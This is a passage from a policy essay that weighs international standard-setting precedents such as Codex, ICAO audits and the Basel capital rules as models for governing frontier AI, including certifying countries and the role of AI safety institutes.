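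A participant list can still mislead if it groups business associations with public-interest groups. In July 2017 Codex held a side event on what non-governmental organisations could contribute to its work, with a panel that included the Grocery Manufacturers Association, the International Grain Trade Coalition and the World Sugar Research Organisation. According to Baby Milk Action's *To be trustworthy Codex standards should be protected from commercial influence* (2017), nearly all the organisations there, apart from the campaigners' own network, represented large corporate interests or took money from them. The campaigners want Codex to list the two kinds of organisation separately, which would take few resources. An AI committee could go further and publish consultants' clients and the main funders of non-profits. Lin argues that the debate over Codex's legitimacy has neglected such procedural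 matters, especially transparency and avoiding conflicts of interest.

### Paying for participation, and giving it votes

Subsidies are meant to help people who cannot afford to attend years of meetings. The Codex Trust Fund at first paid mostly for delegates' travel, but since 2016 it has put more money into the national offices that prepare a country's position. This makes sense because delegates have little to say without scientists or officials to support them. The results are modest so far, judging by how few low-income delegations attended the formula committee. Subsidies can also raise concerns about conflicts of interest, and Baby Milk Action lists the Trust Fund's financing among the topics that did so in 2017.

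A stronger version gives under-represented groups votes as well as seats. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies wood from well-managed forests, divides its general assembly into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting power, so timber companies cannot outvote everyone else by sending more people. Greenpeace International, a founding member, still left in 2018 because it no longer trusted certification to protect forests consistently. Balanced voting can prevent one group from dominating a standards body, but it doesn't ensure that the resulting standards are strict.

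### Keeping scientists apart from negotiators

A separate scientific panel stops governments from bargaining over facts. The members of JECFA, the expert committee that advises Codex on additives, serve as individuals rather than as government delegates. Even in the ractopamine dispute, governments did not renegotiate the committee's numbers.

Critics question whether the panel is also independent of industry. JECFA relies heavily on manufacturer-sponsored studies, as it did for ractopamine. In 2023 the campaign group US Right to Know reported that at least six of the 13 experts who reviewed the sweetener aspartame had ties to an institute long funded by food companies, including Coca-Cola. Such ties do not show that the experts were wrong, and people who know a substance well have often worked with its makers. A panel would be easier to trust if it published its members' interests and could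 commission its own studies.

For frontier AI, the data would be harder to get than the experts, because developers hold most of it. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI to summarise existing research without prescribing policy. Unlike JECFA, the panel cannot recommend a limit to a standards body.

### An explicit right to be stricter

Trade law can turn a standard into a ceiling, because WTO members that exceed it may have to defend their reasons. Some other treaties guard against this by stating an unconditional right to exceed their requirements. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets its parties take more stringent measures than it requires. The WHO's tobacco treaty encourages its parties to do the same. Australia went beyond that treaty with plain packaging and won at the WTO because of its public-health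 evidence, not because of the clause.

In 2023, Codex members rejected a narrower protection, the British footnote on trade in meat from cattle treated with zilpaterol. Exporters have good reason to resist such clauses, since each country that uses one adds a requirement they must meet. An AI standard would need only one sentence, though, saying that governments may require further tests or refuse to allow a release.

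### Expiry dates and faster revision

ISO and IEC typically revise a standard every five years, although a committee may start earlier (Fort, 2024, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*). ISO also publishes lighter documents that lapse after a few years unless a committee makes them more permanent.

Shipping shows how much the amendment procedure matters. Under the 1960 treaty on safety at sea, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the parties had accepted it, and none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 ever received enough acceptances. Under the 1974 version, most technical amendments take effect on a set date unless enough governments object, and amendments have regularly taken effect this way.

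An AI standard could lose its legal effect after, say, 18 months unless its committee renewed it. This would stop governments from using an obsolete standard to justify their rules. But companies would lose some certainty, and members who disliked a strict standard could end its legal effect by delaying its renewal. It would be safer to let only the presumption in favour of minimal rules expire, while stricter national laws stayed in force.

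### Rules that governments write themselves

Governments can guard against a standards committee that delivers late or produces a weak standard by keeping the power to write the requirements themselves. The European Commission used this power in 2022 to adopt common specifications that set minimum accuracy levels for high-risk diagnostic tests, including those for HIV and hepatitis. Officials could set these levels because laboratories know how to check a test against samples from people with and without an infection.

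The Commission has declined to do the same for JTC 21's overdue AI standards. A fallback can end a delay caused by disagreement or poor organisation, but not one caused by gaps in the science, and for frontier models the Commission would face the same shortage of reliable measurements as a private committee.

### Civil aviation: comply or notify

These safeguards leave trade law's main imbalance in place, since a country with weak rules still has little reason to improve them. Civil aviation creates such a reason. The Chicago Convention of 1944 established the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that now has 193 member states. Three of the convention's articles give its standards force:

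- Article 37: governments undertake to cooperate in making their aviation rules as uniform as practicable.
- Article 38: a government that cannot comply with a standard, or keeps a different rule, must notify ICAO immediately.
- Article 33: governments must recognise one another's aircraft certificates and crew licences if the requirements behind them at least meet ICAO's minimum standards.

Suppose ICAO requires older airline pilots to have a medical examination every six months. If a country examines them only once a year, it must report the difference, and other countries may refuse its pilots. If it examines them every three months, it also differs from the standard, but other countries must still recognise its licences.

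Notification depends on governments reporting their own shortcomings, so audits check those governments. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began assessing other countries' oversight in 1992, and ICAO began its own mandatory audits in 1999. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* describes how auditors ask each government a standard set of questions in eight areas, such as pilot licensing and accident investigation. They look for evidence that it has adequate laws, qualified inspectors and a way of resolving safety problems. Each unsatisfactory answer produces a finding, and a country's score is the percentage of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily. The world average was 69% in 2025, according to ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*.

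ICAO publishes the results but imposes no penalties. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes how large aviation markets impose them instead. If the FAA finds that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards, it can restrict that country's airlines. It downgraded Mexico in May 2021, and Mexican airlines kept their existing US routes but could not add new ones until September 2023. China accepts foreign flight crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum. Governments therefore comply mainly to keep their airlines' access to foreign airports.

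Countries do respond to the audits, but progress is uneven. Izuora (2026), in *Nigeria Records Improved Aviation Safety Performance*, reports that Nigeria's score rose from 70.12% in 2023 to 91.45% in April 2026. Audits from 2022 to 2024 produced the lowest scores, 57.14% on average, for resolving known safety problems, which suggests that passing a law is easier than enforcing it. According to ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026), auditors identified 2,862 findings and closed 985 in 2025, and 20 activities were completed while seven were postponed.

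The audits only partly explain why airlines had just four fatal accidents on 38 million flights in 2025. Trager and colleagues attribute aviation safety to a network of national regulators, regional bodies, airlines and airports. Aviation also had decades of accident investigations to learn from, and crashes are hard to hide.

### Banking: standards without a treaty

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision has influenced national law without a treaty. It consists of central banks and banking regulators, and its decisions have no legal force. Its best-known standard, from 1988, sets a minimum level of capital for internationally active banks, equal to 8% of their assets, with each asset weighted by its risk. A bank with €100 million of loans counted at full weight needs at least €8 million of capital, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer any.

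National governments turn the rules into law, and the committee then reviews its members' laws and publishes grades. In 2014 it found the United States "largely compliant" and the EU "materially non-compliant". The EU still kept some of the exemptions the reviewers had criticised, so a bad grade isn't enough to make a large market change its rules.

Outside pressure is stronger for banks and countries that depend on foreign money. Investors and credit-rating agencies compare banks' capital ratios, so a poorly capitalised bank may have to pay more to borrow. Regulators can also refuse entry to a foreign bank if they distrust its supervision at home. Many countries outside the committee have adopted its rules for these reasons. The pressure works through access to funding and foreign markets, rather than access to airports as in aviation. Basel rules are explicit minimums, and Switzerland requires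 more capital than they do from its largest banks.

Industry has still influenced the content. The 2004 version let large banks use their own models to calculate risk, which could lower the capital they needed. After the 2008 financial crisis, the committee limited this benefit. Under a rule it agreed in 2017, a bank's risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of the standard method's figure. If the standard method gives €100 million and the bank's model gives €60 million, the bank must use €72.5 million. The EU began phasing in this minimum only in 2025.

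The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers similar freedom by letting them define their own risk tiers. A common minimum could limit that freedom, as the floor does for banks, but regulators would first need a standard method for calculating AI risk. Market pressure would also be weaker on AI developers than on banks. A bank's creditors have a reason to watch its capital ratio because they lose money if it fails. An AI developer's customers would bear only a tiny share of the harm from a catastrophe, and they have no comparable number to watch.

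### Certifying countries and restricting trade

Trager and colleagues want to adapt the aviation model to AI. Under their plan, governments would create an International AI Organization that certifies countries instead of companies:

1. The organisation works with national regulators to agree on minimum standards for regulating civilian AI.
2. It checks whether each country has adopted the standards in law and can enforce them.
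3. Participating governments ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries.
4. They may also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to those countries.

The standards could require national licences for AI companies, large data centres and models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The proposal gives 10²⁴ operations as an example, a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A country without the staff to supervise its developers could ask the international organisation to monitor them.

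Suppose a phone maker in a certified country uses a model trained in an uncertified one. Other certified countries would refuse the phones, so the maker would have a reason to switch models. The uncertified country would lose business because its rules were too weak.

Governments often fail to enforce agreements because each hopes others will bear the cost. The plan could avoid this by making the trade bans themselves a condition of certification, so that a government that kept importing uncertified AI would lose its own access. Trager and colleagues concede that this takes more political will at the start, and that if one important market left, others might follow in turn.

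The plan's import bans would still be subject to trade law, and an uncertified WTO member could complain of discrimination. The closest precedent is an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the way the United States applied the ban. In 2001 it accepted a revised version that let countries use different methods if they were comparably effective. An AI ban would probably have a better chance of surviving a complaint if it allowed the same flexibility.

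### AI safety institutes and standards

Certification needs standards, and government AI safety institutes could help write them. Fort argues that these institutes combine technical expertise with public authority and already work together across borders. In SC 42, the AI committee of ISO and IEC, national standards bodies mostly lack deep AI expertise and consult domestic stakeholders, which can leave them dependent on industry. An institute could also counter capture by advising its country's delegation on behalf of the public.

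Fort compares three groups that could write safety standards. The ratings are judgements, not measurements.

| Members | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 11 signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, including the United States, the EU, Japan and South Korea | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds, test methods and management procedures |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Basic procedures that build trust, such as plans for responding to incidents |
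| The broad membership of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared terms and technical compatibility |

Fort suggests using all three. The Seoul group could, for example, agree on a test method and then submit it to SC 42 for wider adoption. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, by Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), similarly expects the institutes to contribute expertise to existing standards bodies, which should improve and speed up the work.

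Their network has moved more slowly and cautiously. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a December 2025 meeting in San Diego, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its ten members include the United States, the EU and Kenya, but not China.

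By July 2026, when members met in Seoul, the network had finished its first best-practice document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It recommends that independent evaluators using existing computer-graded tests define what they want to measure before they start, check whether the model may have seen the questions in training, and compare automated grades with human ones. It also recommends trying to draw out a model's full abilities, since a poor prompt can make a capable model look weak.

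The document is useful groundwork for a standard test method, but it leaves out much of what a safety standard would need. It does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents, or tests of how likely a model is to behave in a particular way. It also does not cover how to interpret results, so it offers no limit that a regulator could apply. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says further guidance will focus particularly on agents.

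The institutes also answer to governments with their own economic interests. The American institute said in February 2026 that it would use the network to promote sound measurement and to "advocate for U.S. interests" (NIST, 2026). Its technical work may still be excellent, but whether the institutes represent the public, as Fort hopes, depends on what their governments want from them.

### Verification, great-power consent and speed

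Inspectors may find it hard to tell whether a country deserves its certificate. Aviation auditors can examine licences, inspection records and airports, but overseeing frontier AI may require access to algorithms and training methods that rival companies and governments would like to steal. Trager and colleagues would therefore have national regulators inspect companies and the international body inspect the regulators. This protects secrets, but it makes the certificate depend on regulators who may want their own companies to succeed.

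Customs officers would also struggle to tell which model helped design or run a product. A company could hide the model's origin, and many products will use several models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Ho and colleagues (2023), notes that some observers want more intrusive oversight, including detecting and inspecting large data centres. Such oversight would help show where developers train large models, but not whether those models are safe.

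Military AI is another gap. Trager and colleagues deliberately exclude it, and exemptions for defence and national security recur across the AI frameworks in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). A certified country could move a dangerous project into an exempt programme, and outsiders might never learn of it.

Great powers would have to consent to much of this. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that great powers' interests diverge more over AI than they did over aviation or the spread of nuclear weapons. In 2026 the White House rejected global governance of AI. A group of smaller markets would hurt themselves badly by refusing every American model. A club of allied countries could start sooner and share secrets more easily, but outsiders would be less inclined to accept its rules.

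The origins of the Basel rules suggest that a small group of countries can spread a standard if it controls the market. In January 1987 American and British regulators agreed on common capital rules and raised the prospect of applying them to foreign banks. Japan, whose banks were expanding abroad with little capital, soon joined the talks, and the Basel Committee adopted a wider accord in 1988. For AI, a group with comparable power would probably have to include the United States and perhaps China.

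Speed is a problem for every version. Trager and colleagues wanted governments to settle the structure of the new organisation within six months of a global summit. More than three years after they published the plan, no such organisation exists. The institutes' network took about 20 months to finish non-binding guidance on one of the easier kinds of testing.

*Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, an Oxford study that draws on interviews, proposes that traditional standards bodies handle well-established issues while more specialised partners deal with technical questions at the frontier. A slow-moving standard could, for instance, require developers to pass the current version of a test that a safety institute updates. Governments would then need a way to stop a bad update from becoming law, such as the American regulator's power to reject a new version of the toy standard.
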